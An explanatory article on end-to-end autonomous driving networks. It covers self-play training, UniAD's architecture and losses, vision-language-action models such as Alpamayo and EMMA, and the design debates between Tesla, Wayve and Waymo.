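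3. The student's perception layers learned to treat real camera images like the matching box drawings, while its planning layers stayed fixed.

Rowe and colleagues tested the resulting model in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from recorded streets. It scored 38.5 for driving, against 35.7 for the same architecture trained by cloning human drivers. A simpler planner that outputs only one trajectory scored 33.2 with their training method and 20.7 with human cloning. When they trained this simpler planner in their box world by plain cloning, it scored 18.6. With DAgger and only one car under the student's control, it scored 30.1. Most of the gain over plain cloning therefore came from the planner learning to correct its own mistakes, and having the student control the other cars too added a little more.

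The self-play system scored lower than the clone in HUGSIM's most extreme scenarios, 21.6 against 32.5, because it gave way to aggressive cars and often got stuck. The clone tended to drive fast enough to escape them, but its average collision speed across the whole test was 5.3 metres per second, against 1.9 for the self-play system. On the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark, the self-play system scored 50.1, above the ordinary clone's 48.3 but below the 54.7 of a clone trained with additional simulated recovery data. Rowe and colleagues did not test their system on a road.

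### Errors in the simulator and the reward

A network trained in simulation also learns the simulator's faults. In comma.ai's redrawn frames, visual flaws grew as the simulated car moved away from the recorded path, and the network learned to steer by these flaws, which don't exist on real roads. Goff and colleagues added noise to limit how much visual detail reached the steering part of the network. Other cars in the redrawn scenes also keep to their recorded paths, even if the simulated car swerves at them. Goff and colleagues' world model had a different fault. When they commanded a half-metre sideways shift, the generated video showed a smaller one.

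*X-World* (2026), which describes a simulator from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, requires the generated video to follow the car's actions exactly, agree across all cameras and remain stable over long runs. Simplified worlds avoid some visual flaws by leaving things out. Rowe and colleagues' boxes cannot represent debris or bad weather, and their pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded movements whatever the car does.

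Errors in the reward can be just as harmful. Suppose a car earns 2 points for passing a cyclist without waiting and loses 100 for a collision. If squeezing past carries a 1% risk of collision, the expected score is 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 1, so training favours squeezing past. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected score is −8, and the car learns to wait. If the penalty is very large compared with the reward for progress, the car may hardly move.

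A network can also score higher on safety while making less progress. In one *World Engine* experiment, the network was trained on fixed replays of artificial rare events instead of traffic that responded to it. The share of difficult scenes it survived rose from 73.7% to 87.2%, but its progress score fell from 46.7 to 32.5. With the full method, the network survived slightly more scenes without losing progress. *World Engine* still cautions that hand-written rewards may miss much of what people want from a driver. Rowe and colleagues expect the most capable real-world systems to combine self-play with human driving data.

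## How is a modern end-to-end driving network built?

Structured end-to-end systems have many more readable outputs than the later PilotNet, which produced lane boundaries and candidate trajectories. An influential example is UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving), which Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). UniAD detects road users, maps the road, forecasts traffic and plans a trajectory in one network. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes UniAD as a conceptual turning point because it organised the other tasks around planning.

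### From camera images to a plan

UniAD takes in images from six cameras around the car. An image network turns each image into features, which are lists of numbers describing its regions. Another network, the BEV encoder, rearranges these features into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid of 200 by 200 cells that reaches about 51 metres from the car in each direction. Each cell is about half a metre across and holds 256 learned numbers.

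The rest of the network works from this grid. Its parts exchange queries, each a list of 256 numbers that stands for one thing in the scene, such as a cyclist or a lane line. A query gathers information through attention, a calculation that gives each part of the input a weight according to its relevance and adds up the weighted contents. UniAD then works through five tasks:

1. **Tracking.** The network starts with 900 queries for objects it has not yet detected. A query that picks out the cyclist carries over to the next frame, so no separate step has to match old detections with new ones. If the cyclist disappears behind a van, the query survives for two seconds. One extra query represents the car itself.
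2. **Mapping.** A further 300 queries pick out lanes, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings, and one more covers the drivable area.
3. **Motion forecasting.** The network predicts six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds, using the map and the other road users' queries.
4. **Occupancy.** It predicts which grid cells will contain something, now and at half-second intervals for two seconds.
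5. **Planning.** The planner combines the car's own query with a command (left, right or straight on), consults the grid again and outputs six positions covering three seconds. A final calculation moves these positions away from cells that the network expects to be occupied.

Because the planner reads the grid directly, it can respond to objects that the tracker has missed. Hu and colleagues show a scene in which the tracker at first missed a car speeding towards a junction and never detected a stationary one. The planner's attention was still strong at both. This is one scene, chosen by the designers, so it shows that such recoveries can happen but not how often. In another of their scenes, the tracker misjudged the size of a large white trailer that filled the road.

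### One loss for five tasks

Developers train a network like this by minimising a weighted sum of errors, one for each task:

L = w₁L_track + w₂L_map + w₃L_motion + w₄L_occ + w₅L_plan

In UniAD the five outer weights all equal 1, and the balancing happens inside the terms:

- L_track penalises wrong labels, with a weight of 2, and errors in the position and size of boxes, with a weight of 0.25.
- L_map does the same for road elements and also penalises predicted shapes that overlap poorly with the real ones.
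- L_motion penalises the network for giving a low probability to the path that a road user took.
- L_occ checks whether the network marked each cell correctly as occupied or empty, and how well the predicted shapes match the real ones.
- L_plan is the squared distance from the human driver's trajectory plus 2.5 times a collision penalty.

The collision penalty measures the overlap between the car's planned box and the boxes of other road users, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the plan is half a metre off the human's path at some point. The distance penalty is 0.5² = 0.25 whichever side the error is on. If the error is towards the cyclist and makes the boxes overlap by 0.1, the collision penalty adds another 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. UniAD repeats the check with slightly larger boxes and smaller weights, so passing very close also adds a penalty.

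In principle, the planning error can travel back through all of these tasks to the camera images. But Hu and colleagues trained tracking and mapping first, then froze the image network and the BEV encoder to save memory while they trained all five tasks together, so the planning error never adjusted the layers that turn pixels into the grid. By the strict definition, the published UniAD was end-to-end only from the grid onwards.

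### Which tasks help planning?

Hu and colleagues trained versions of the network with different tasks and compared their plans with recorded human driving in nuScenes, a public dataset:

| Tasks trained with planning | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion forecasting | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
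| The same four, each in a separate branch | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

Tracking, mapping and motion forecasting together brought the plan about 10% closer to the human's path but barely changed the collision rate. Adding occupancy forecasting cut collisions by 40% and hardly affected the distance from the human's path. Some of that gain may come from the final calculation that moves the plan away from occupied cells, which can't run without an occupancy forecast. In a separate experiment, turning this calculation on reduced the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05% but slightly increased the distance from the human's path.

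The evidence that tracking and mapping improve planning is indirect, because none of these versions removed only tracking or only mapping. Adding both to a network that only forecast motion reduced its forecasting error by 9.7%, and Hu and colleagues infer that better forecasts lead to better plans.

The last row of the table suggests that tasks help only if they exchange information, but a later experiment with a system called PARA-Drive suggests otherwise. The Signal Path's *Same Building Blocks, Different Machines*, an engineer's overview of the field, reports that PARA-Drive's designers could remove most of the links between modules. Their fully parallel version planned as well as the chained one and ran 2.77 times faster. The extra tasks may matter mostly as training for the shared features, and UniAD's separate branches may have done badly for some other reason.

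All these UniAD figures also come from open-loop tests, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out. A "collision" in these tests means only that the planned path crossed another road user's recorded position. Open-loop scores predicted driving performance poorly for ChauffeurNet and the comma.ai networks, so UniAD's ranking of tasks is tentative.

### Planning without hand-labelled objects

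UniAD's extra tasks need recordings in which people have marked the objects and the road, so some developers leave these tasks out. The system in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) collided in 0.43% of cases at three seconds, against 0.71% for UniAD, and ran 3.4 times as fast. This comparison was also open-loop, but it shows that a network can match UniAD's score without UniAD's chain of modules.

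A network trained only on trajectories gets little information from each example. A recording may show that the driver moved over by 1.4 metres, but not whether this was to avoid a van, a cyclist or a pothole. In *EponaV2*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that networks without perception labels often struggle to understand complex scenes. Their network takes front-camera video and the car's past movements as input. During training, it also predicts the next frame, the distance to everything in that frame and features that identify the objects. Existing vision models generate the target distances and features, so nobody has to label them by hand.

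In the car, EponaV2 can plan without producing the distance and object maps, so it gives up UniAD's readable steps but keeps much of its extra training. Xu and colleagues report the best results on three benchmarks among networks trained without manual perception labels.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model starts from a language model already trained on huge amounts of text and images. Developers hope it will apply its general knowledge to scenes that are rare in driving data, such as a police officer directing traffic around a fallen tree.

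*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a research model that Waymo built from Google's Gemini. The model takes camera images and a text prompt that contains the car's recent positions and a route command, such as "turn left". It writes the car's next positions as ordinary digits. The only labels it needs to learn this task are the positions that the recorded car went on to occupy. With different prompts, the same model can list objects or describe the lanes, and training on all three tasks together improved results on each.

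EMMA can also write an explanation in four parts: the scene, the important objects and their coordinates, what those objects are doing, and a driving decision such as keeping the current low speed. Other software generated the example explanations for training. Hwang and colleagues found that putting the explanation before or after the trajectory made little difference. A trajectory written first cannot depend on the explanation that follows, so this result suggests that training on explanations helped the model more than using its own explanation to produce the trajectory.

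NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is a current example, and its designers tied the text more closely to the driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a route instruction. The model then writes a short "Chain of Causation" linking a driving decision to its causes. For the cyclist and the van, it might write "nudge left within the lane because the van's door may open".

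People and software created the training examples by choosing decisions from a fixed list, with at most one for speed and one for steering. They could cite only evidence visible before the decision. Earlier datasets included vague advice to be cautious, and sometimes causes that appeared only later in the video.

A smaller network called the action expert produces the trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that it draws on the language model's internal features for both the images and the text. Its output is 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second over 6.4 seconds. Each pair contains an acceleration and a curvature, the same 1/r that PilotNet used for steering. Software then works out the car's path step by step:

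next speed = speed + 0.1 × acceleration

next heading ≈ heading + 0.1 × curvature × speed

At a steady 10 metres per second and a curvature of 0.01, the car turns by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, at each step. NVIDIA's researchers first trained the model on positions, but sensor noise in the recordings interfered with the training.

In closed-loop simulation, Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that output only trajectories. These are NVIDIA's own results, and they don't establish that the model's text accurately explains why it chose a trajectory.

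The models have since grown. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists 8.2 billion parameters for the language model and 2.3 billion for the action expert. Alpamayo 2 Super, released for commercial use in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA attributes 32 billion of them to the reasoning model and 2 billion to the action expert, and says in its *LLM Info* that it trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 115,000 hours of driving video.

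A model of that size is too large and too slow to run in a car, so developers use it as a "teacher" that labels driving data, and a small model learns from the labels. This process is called distillation. In NVIDIA's version, the teacher supplies both reasoning text and trajectories. NVIDIA's in-car model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has a language model of 2 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in simulation improved its closed-loop driving performance by 48.9%. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* notes that NVIDIA gives the large model away and sells the chips that run the small ones, so the company has a commercial interest in this arrangement.

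### Passing left or passing right

Alpamayo's action expert starts from random noise, which may seem an odd way to plan a drive. The reason is that a scene often has more than one good answer. Suppose a mattress is lying in the middle of a wide one-way street. Half of the recorded drivers passed 2 metres to its left (y = −2) and half passed 2 metres to its right (y = +2). If a network outputs a single value of y and training minimises the squared error, the average error is

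½(y + 2)² + ½(y − 2)² = y² + 4

This is smallest at y = 0, so the network learns to drive straight into the mattress. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because their average is still 0.

UniAD avoids this problem when it forecasts other road users. It gives each one six paths, and describes the future as a mixture:

p(path) = π₁N₁(path) + π₂N₂(path) + … + π₆N₆(path)

Each N is a bell-shaped distribution centred on one path, and the probabilities π add up to 1. The model can then give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, and almost none to the paths between them. However, UniAD outputs only one trajectory for its own car and trains it partly on squared distance. The route command distinguishes a left turn from a right turn at a junction but doesn't specify which side of a mattress to pass. UniAD relies on its collision penalty and final adjustment to keep the trajectory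 away from the middle.

Other planners choose from a fixed set of trajectories. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how one of them, VADv2, learns a probability for each trajectory in a large set. Passing on the left and passing on the right are separate trajectories, so the network doesn't need to average them.

Alpamayo uses flow matching, a method closely related to the diffusion models that generate images. In training, the software takes a human action a and some random noise ε, and mixes them:

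z = (1 − t)ε + ta

At t = 0 the mixture z is all noise, ε, and at t = 1 it is the human action, a. The network takes z and t as input and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. To plan, it starts with fresh noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps.

The network still learns an average, but now it is the average direction at each point along the way. At the start, the noise is unrelated to the side the driver chose, so the average direction points towards the middle. Later, a point to the right of centre is more likely to be on its way to +2 than to −2, so the average direction there points right. Noise therefore ends near +2 if it starts on the right and near −2 if it starts on the left.

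This leaves the choice of side partly to chance. Alpamayo 1 generates only one trajectory by default, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). The reasoning text can fix the side before the trajectory is generated, because the labelling rules require a nudge or a lane change to specify left or right. Otherwise, a car that replans several times a second could waver between the two sides, as ALVINN did at a fork.

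*UniTeD* (2026) provides some evidence that generating trajectories with diffusion improves driving. The system, which uses diffusion for both perception and planning, scored 87.3 in closed-loop simulation, compared with 45.8 for UniAD. But three years of other improvements also contributed to that gap, and on another measure UniTeD beat a similar system without diffusion by only 1.6 points.

### Computation and delay

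UniAD has just 125 million parameters, but Hu and colleagues measured its speed at 1.8 frames per second on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor. At that rate, a car moving at 50 km/h travels almost 8 metres between frames. Object detection, including building the grid, accounts for about three-quarters of the arithmetic. Detection alone runs at 4.2 frames per second, so the remaining tasks more than halve the network's speed.

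Vision-language-action models are also slowed by writing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token requires another pass through the language model. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* identifies this reasoning text as the main bottleneck, followed by the steps that turn noise into a trajectory. EMMA could save time by writing its trajectory first and stopping there.

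Images use tokens too. *Alpamayo-R1* normally turns each small camera image into 160 tokens, so seven cameras produce 1,120 tokens for a single moment. An alternative encoder first combines the views into one 3D representation and uses only 288 tokens, however many cameras the car has.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. For Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA gives 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to trajectory on its DRIVE AGX Thor in-car computer. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time. The Edge model saves computation by writing out its reasoning only when needed. This helps most in routine driving, but writing out the reasoning adds delay in difficult scenes, where a late decision is more likely to matter.

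## Why did Tesla and Wayve drop hand-written driving rules?

Tesla sold a modular system for years before it gave customers an end-to-end network in January 2024. Wayve set out from the start to build such a network and now supplies it to carmakers. Both companies argue that engineers can't write good driving down as rules, and that a network can learn it from examples.

### How Tesla's cars planned before 2024

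Tesla calls its driver-assistance software Full Self-Driving (FSD), although customers have to supervise it. In v11, which most American users received in 2023, neural networks detected the lanes and road users, and a largely hand-coded planner chose the trajectory. Tesla's engineers had presented a planner of this kind in autumn 2022. The notes *Tesla autopilot planning* (2023) and CleanTechnica's *Similarities Between Tesla FSD And Cruise, Argo AI, & Waymo* describe roughly these steps:

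1. Pick possible goals, either from the detected lanes or from a path learned from human driving.
2. Generate a rough trajectory to each goal, by numerical optimisation or with a small neural network.
3. Simulate each trajectory, and branch wherever the car would have to interact with someone, for example by giving way or going first.
4. Score the results for collisions, comfort and the likelihood that a human driver would take over.

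The planner had to choose a trajectory every 50 milliseconds, even at a junction with more than 20 road users and 100 possible interactions. It already used some learning, because a network that Tesla had trained on past interventions estimated takeovers. But engineers had designed the search and decided what counted as a good result.

### From v12 to v15

| Version | First customers | Main change |
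|---|---|---|
| v12 | January 2024 | One network drives on city streets |
| Later builds of v12.5 | September 2024 | A network drives on highways too |
| v13 | December 2024 | Runs only on Tesla's newer in-car computer, HW4 |
| v14 | October 2025 | About 1 billion parameters by v14.3 |
| v15 | November 2026 | New vision encoder, and reportedly about 10 billion parameters |

Tesla replaced the hand-written rules on city streets first, although highways are usually simpler. For most of 2024, the same car used a network in town and hand-written rules on the highway. *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025) dates the highway change to the end of September, partway through v12.5. Highway statistics for v12.5 may therefore mix the two designs.

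The later versions kept the basic design but changed the network and its supporting software. TeslaMagz's *Tesla teases V15 update with 10x larger unsupervised AI system* reports that for v14.3, released in April 2026, Tesla rebuilt the compiler and runtime, which translate the network for the car's chip and run it there. The figures of 1 billion and 10 billion parameters come from BGR's *Elon Musk Claims Tesla's New Samsung AI Chip Will Be 40x Faster*, published before v15 appeared, so the larger figure describes a plan. IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, also gives a tenfold increase. Elluswamy told investors on that call that Tesla's robotaxis were already running an early v15 with about 40% of its planned improvements.

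Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that the first customers received v15 on 21 November. Tesla's release notes describe a new vision encoder, the part that turns camera images into features. The company trained it on millions of internet videos and uses it in its robotaxis and its humanoid robot, Optimus, too. Tesla claims that v15 reduces critical interventions by a factor of 25 but has not published the baseline rate.

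### What Tesla has documented, and what it has only asserted

Tesla has outlined its design in release notes and in Elluswamy's 2025 talk, and customers can see some of the results. It has also published safety data to support European approval, including collision rates and tests on fixed routes in six European cities, on its *Article 39* dashboard. These data measure how the cars drive and don't show how the software is designed. Outsiders can't inspect the network or check how much code surrounds it.

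The best-known claim about that code comes from the release notes for v12, which Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* quotes. Tesla wrote that the network was "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Elon Musk had gone further when he demonstrated v12 in August 2023. As InsideEVs reported, he said that there was "no line of code that says there is a roundabout", whereas v11 had more than 300,000 lines of explicit control code. (He also had to take over at a red light.)

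Tesla's written claim covered only city streets, and the rules for highways stayed in use for another eight months. It gave the amount of code that Tesla replaced, but not the amount that remained. Some code had to remain to run the network, pass it a route and send its output to the steering and brakes.

Some of v15's features also look like ordinary program logic. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a car that slows for speed cameras unless its driver has overridden it twice at the same one. The car also will not reverse by itself at the destination if there is a bicycle rack on the tow hitch. Tesla may have trained a network to do these things, but a few lines of code would be the obvious way. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Tesla removed most of its hand-written planner, but not that the car drives without any rules.

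### Why a puddle is hard to program

Elluswamy's first argument in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* is that human preferences are hard to write as code. Even ordinary braking involves a preference. A car at 50 km/h can stop in about 48 metres by slowing at 2 metres per second squared, or in about 19 metres at 5. Both may be safe, but passengers find the shorter stop unpleasant, and drivers behind may find the longer one annoyingly slow. Preferences also change with speed and situation.

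His main example is a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through it or swing into the oncoming lane, which is normally a bad idea but is fine here because the road ahead is visibly empty. Suppose an engineer gives a cost of 5 to driving through a puddle and a cost of 20 to entering the oncoming lane. The car will always drive through. If the engineer cuts the second cost to 4, the car will always go round, even on a blind bend. A better formula would be

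cost of going round = 4 + 100 × probability of meeting another car

Going round the puddle has a penalty of 4.1 on a clear road with a probability of 0.001, which is lower than the penalty for driving through it. The penalty for going round rises to 14 on a blind bend with a probability of 0.1, so the car stays in its lane. Engineers can therefore write the rule, but they also have to allow for a deeper puddle, a higher speed, or a pedestrian whom the car would splash. They have to choose the values 4 and 100, and make sure that the new penalties don't make the car drive worse in other situations.

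In a written version of his argument quoted by Teslarati, Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems". A network that imitates how people drove when they met similar puddles doesn't need anyone to choose the numbers.

But the network may learn the wrong lesson from those drivers. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a blog essay replying to Elluswamy, suggests that the network could learn to steer around any large, dark, reflective patch, and would then swerve for a sheet of black plastic. Such causal confusion kept Codevilla and colleagues' simulated cars stopped. Learning from people also still depends on engineers' judgement, because Tesla chooses which recordings to train on.

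The puddle is a good argument for a learned planner, but a much weaker one for a network without recognisable parts. UniAD's planner reads the bird's-eye grid directly, so it could in principle learn about puddles from human trajectories even though none of its components has a label for them. A learned planner that received only boxes and lane lines could not learn this.

### Ill-defined interfaces and unpredictable delays

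Elluswamy's second argument is about that difference. He says that the interface between perception and planning is ill-defined, and that passing uncertainty through it is very difficult. In one video from his talk, chickens crossed a road and the car waited for the last one, although there was no risk of a collision. In another, geese were standing still, and the car reversed and went around them. A list of objects might describe both groups as small animals, and a chicken that had paused halfway across would have the same speed as a goose standing still.

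Waymo rejects Tesla's design but agrees with much of this. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can simply list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo avoids such lists by training its components jointly, but it doesn't merge them into a single network.

He also argues that a single network has a more predictable response time. Conventional code can take different branches in different situations, so a planner that searches through possible interactions does more work at a busy junction than on an empty road. A network of fixed size does the same calculations every time. This is an advantage over Tesla's old planner, but UniAD would share most of it because it uses fixed numbers of queries. Tesla may also lose some of this advantage, because Elluswamy said that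 the network can reason in text when a situation requires it. He acknowledged that doing so all the time would cause too much delay.

### Does one network scale better?

Elluswamy's last argument draws on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computation tend to beat those that rely on human knowledge of the problem. A hand-written planner needs new code for each new kind of problem, while a network needs more examples and perhaps more parameters. Elluswamy said that Tesla's approach works across different vehicles, places and weather, and extends to its Optimus robot. However, the Optimus example in the talk showed a network generating video of what the robot would see, not the driving network controlling the robot.

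In another example, a car ahead on the highway spun, hit the barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla was braking at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car reached the barrier. Elluswamy credits this to an end-to-end network trained on a great deal of data. The anticipation is impressive, but Tesla chose the clip, and a structured system with a good forecasting component might have done the same. Comparing the two designs with the same data and computing power would give better evidence. Tesla's change from v11 to v12 can't provide that comparison, because the company replaced rules with learning and separate parts with a single network at the same time.

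A monolithic design has one advantage in scaling, because it needs no labels for objects or lanes. The size of that advantage depends on how much the labels cost and how much they improve the driving.

Tesla still uses intermediate outputs. Elluswamy said that, besides traffic lights and occupied space, the network can predict objects, traffic signs and road boundaries on request. It can also answer questions in plain language and rebuild the scene in 3D from many small, blurred blobs of colour, a method called Gaussian splatting. He described these outputs as auxiliary, but said that predicting them can help the network choose the right controls. UniAD's designers trained it on extra tasks for the same reason.

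On the road, UniAD uses its occupancy forecast to adjust the planned path, so an error in the forecast can change the driving. Tesla, by contrast, says its car needs only the network's control outputs to drive. So even if the network correctly identifies a red light, an engineer can't be sure that this is why the car stopped.

Each of Elluswamy's arguments is strong against v11 but much weaker against a structured end-to-end system. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve understate how modular their own systems are because investors like the idea of a radically different approach.

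### Wayve's first learned driver

Wayve had few hand-written rules to drop. Alex Kendall co-founded the company in 2017, the year he finished a doctorate in deep learning at Cambridge. He wanted to replace what he called the classical robotics approach of dividing up the problem and hand-engineering the pieces.

He and his colleagues described an early trial in a 2018 paper, *Learning to Drive in a Day*. A small car with one camera learned to follow a lane by reinforcement learning, on a real road with a safety driver on board. Its reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. Nobody told the network what a lane was or showed it how to steer. It learned the task in a handful of attempts, but the task was about as simple as ALVINN's. The safety driver also had to catch every mistake, which is tolerable on a quiet lane but would be reckless in city traffic.

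Wayve has since moved to a large network that handles the whole driving task. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall acknowledges that all serious competitors now use deep learning somewhere. He objects to the hand-written interfaces, detailed maps and expensive hardware that he says many still rely on.

Wayve's network may contain specialized parts. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram of its design, but no public explanation of how it works. In 2024, Wayve also wrote about an emergency reflex that could use extra sensors.

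### One driver for many cars and cities

Tesla controls the design of its cars and equips them all with similar cameras. Wayve sells software to companies that choose their own cameras, radar, lidar and chips, so its business depends on the same model working in different cars. But if a carmaker mounts the camera 30 centimetres higher, the same cyclist appears lower in the image, and a network trained only on images from one camera height could misjudge the distance. Training on many vehicles should make a network less sensitive to such changes.

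New cities pose a similar problem, because a system that depends on detailed maps can't drive in a city until someone has surveyed it. Kendall told Shirouzu, the Reuters reporter, that Wayve can drive in a new city without mapping it or writing code for its local quirks. The company says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without this preparation.

The public evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that Wayve's software can drive in different places and different cars. Shirouzu rode in a Ford that the software drove around neighbourhoods in the San Francisco Bay Area, far from the company's home in London. By September 2026 it was also steering automated taxis in London, according to heise online's *Mercedes-Benz will Serienfahrzeuge mit dem Wayve AI Driver ausstatten* (2026). These examples don't show how well the software drove in each place, or how much local data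 Wayve added first. A stronger test would run the same network, unchanged, in a familiar city and a new one, and compare how often the safety drivers took over on similar roads.

Carmakers have still found the claim convincing enough to sign contracts. Shirouzu reports that Nissan plans to use the system in its Elgrand van in Japan in the year ending March 2028, and that Wayve's software will drive Stellantis robotaxis on Uber's network. Musa (2026), in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*, counts the Mercedes-Benz agreement of September 2026 as Wayve's third production deal for consumer cars in nine months.

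Mercedes plans to sell cars with Wayve's software within two years. The driver will remain responsible throughout (Popa, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*). Mercedes already sells a different system, Drive Pilot, that lets drivers look away from the road, but only on motorways, in limited conditions and at up to 95 km/h. The two companies' engineers also had to fit Wayve's software to Mercedes's hardware, operating system and map interfaces, so moving the model to a new car takes additional engineering work.

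These contracts are some evidence of quality, since the carmakers' engineers have seen more of the system than the public has. But Mercedes, Nissan and Stellantis have all invested in Wayve, so the contracts are not independent endorsements. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but told Shirouzu that it was difficult to see how it makes decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop and deploy than traditional ones, but would not call either safer.

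### XPeng and the Chinese carmakers

Chinese carmakers have moved in the same direction. In May 2024 XPeng announced an end-to-end system for its customers' cars, still divided into three parts: XNet for perception, XPlanner for planning and XBrain, a language model for understanding unusual scenes. In November 2025 it presented a vision-language-action model that, according to the company, goes from images to driving actions without first translating the scene into words. This avoids the delay of written reasoning like Alpamayo's, but it also leaves no written reasoning for people to check.

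## Why do Waymo and Mobileye reject a single end-to-end network?

Waymo has given up most of its small modules too, but it hasn't merged them into one network. In its early years it used separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and recognising green lights. Waymo now calls this approach "modular spaghetti" and prefers a few large models that learn which details matter. Yet Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president of onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety standard at the scale on which it operates, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers, doubts that a single network can learn to handle rare situations quickly enough.

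### Inside the Waymo Foundation Model

Waymo outlined its production design in December 2025. The model has three large parts:

- The **sensor fusion encoder** combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects along with embeddings, and it is built for quick reactions.
- The **driving VLM** is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and then fine-tuned on its own driving data. It works from camera images and is meant for rare or confusing scenes.
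- The **world decoder** takes in the results from both. It predicts what other road users will do, maps the road and generates trajectories for the car.

Suppose a vehicle is on fire ahead, with a clear lane beside it. The encoder finds enough room to pass, but the vision-language model can recognise the fire and signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

Waymo had already tried giving the whole task to a vision-language model in EMMA. Dolgov told Understanding AI that such a design is very easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy. Waymo says these models respond too slowly for real-time control and judge positions poorly. Speed may be becoming less of a problem, since NVIDIA reports short delays for its small in-car model.

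Driving errors are used to train all three parts, as in other structured end-to-end systems. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov favours a few large components but says there is "no consensus yet if it should be one component", according to Understanding AI. Waymo does reject a network without readable structure.

Waymo uses the readable objects and road layout to check trajectories in a separate onboard layer, build traffic scenes in a simulator, and score driving with a model called the Critic. According to Dolgov, as reported by Yifan (2026) in *Waymo CEO on L2 to L4 Transition*, if a system accepts only pixels, the simulator must generate a complete visual world for every trial. If the planner can also work from objects, moving a cyclist half a metre means changing a few numbers. Rowe and colleagues avoided similar work by training their self-play teacher on exact positions instead of images.

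The full model is too big to run in a car. Waymo therefore adapts it into three large teachers, for driving, simulating and criticising, and distils each into a smaller student. The student driver in the car keeps the three-part structure. When the Critic flags poor driving on a driverless trip, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driver on them and tests it in simulation before releasing it.

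Readable outputs don't make this model fully transparent, because the decoder also receives embeddings. Something in the embeddings could cause a bad trajectory even if the object list is correct. Bosch, a German parts supplier, has a similar design in which perception, fusion and planning blocks adapt their interfaces during joint training. Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that someone at a conference asked Bosch's Mathias Pillin how interpretable those interfaces were and got no clear answer.

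Waymo hasn't published a test comparing its production model with a single end-to-end network that uses the same data and sensors. It presents its ten lessons as the product of more than 200 million driverless miles, but it changed its software a great deal over those miles. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Yoshida that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that the old safety data still applied would be suspect. Axios also points out that Waymo's argument favours a company with a 15-year head start.

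### Is driver assistance a "false summit"?

The last of Waymo's ten lessons is that improving a Level 2 system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". Waymo argues that a driverless car needs a purpose-built system that has matured through driving with nobody to take over, and that human supervisors may unconsciously deal with situations the software has never had to resolve. For example, a driver sees a lorry reversing out of a yard and brakes early. The recording shows a safe stop, but not whether the software would have stopped or how it would have moved off again. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads the lesson as aimed at Tesla, which trains on data from customers who remain legally responsible for their cars.

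Tesla can reply that its customers' cars and its robotaxis already use the same driving software. On Tesla's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Musk said a software update would turn millions of existing cars into self-driving ones. Dolphin Research, summarising the same call, reports that the robotaxi and customer versions have the same core algorithms and architecture, with small differences such as a parking mode. Elluswamy said in early 2026 that robotaxis in Austin were operating without safety drivers. If so, Tesla is now gaining the driverless experience that Waymo considers essential, using software developed in supervised cars.

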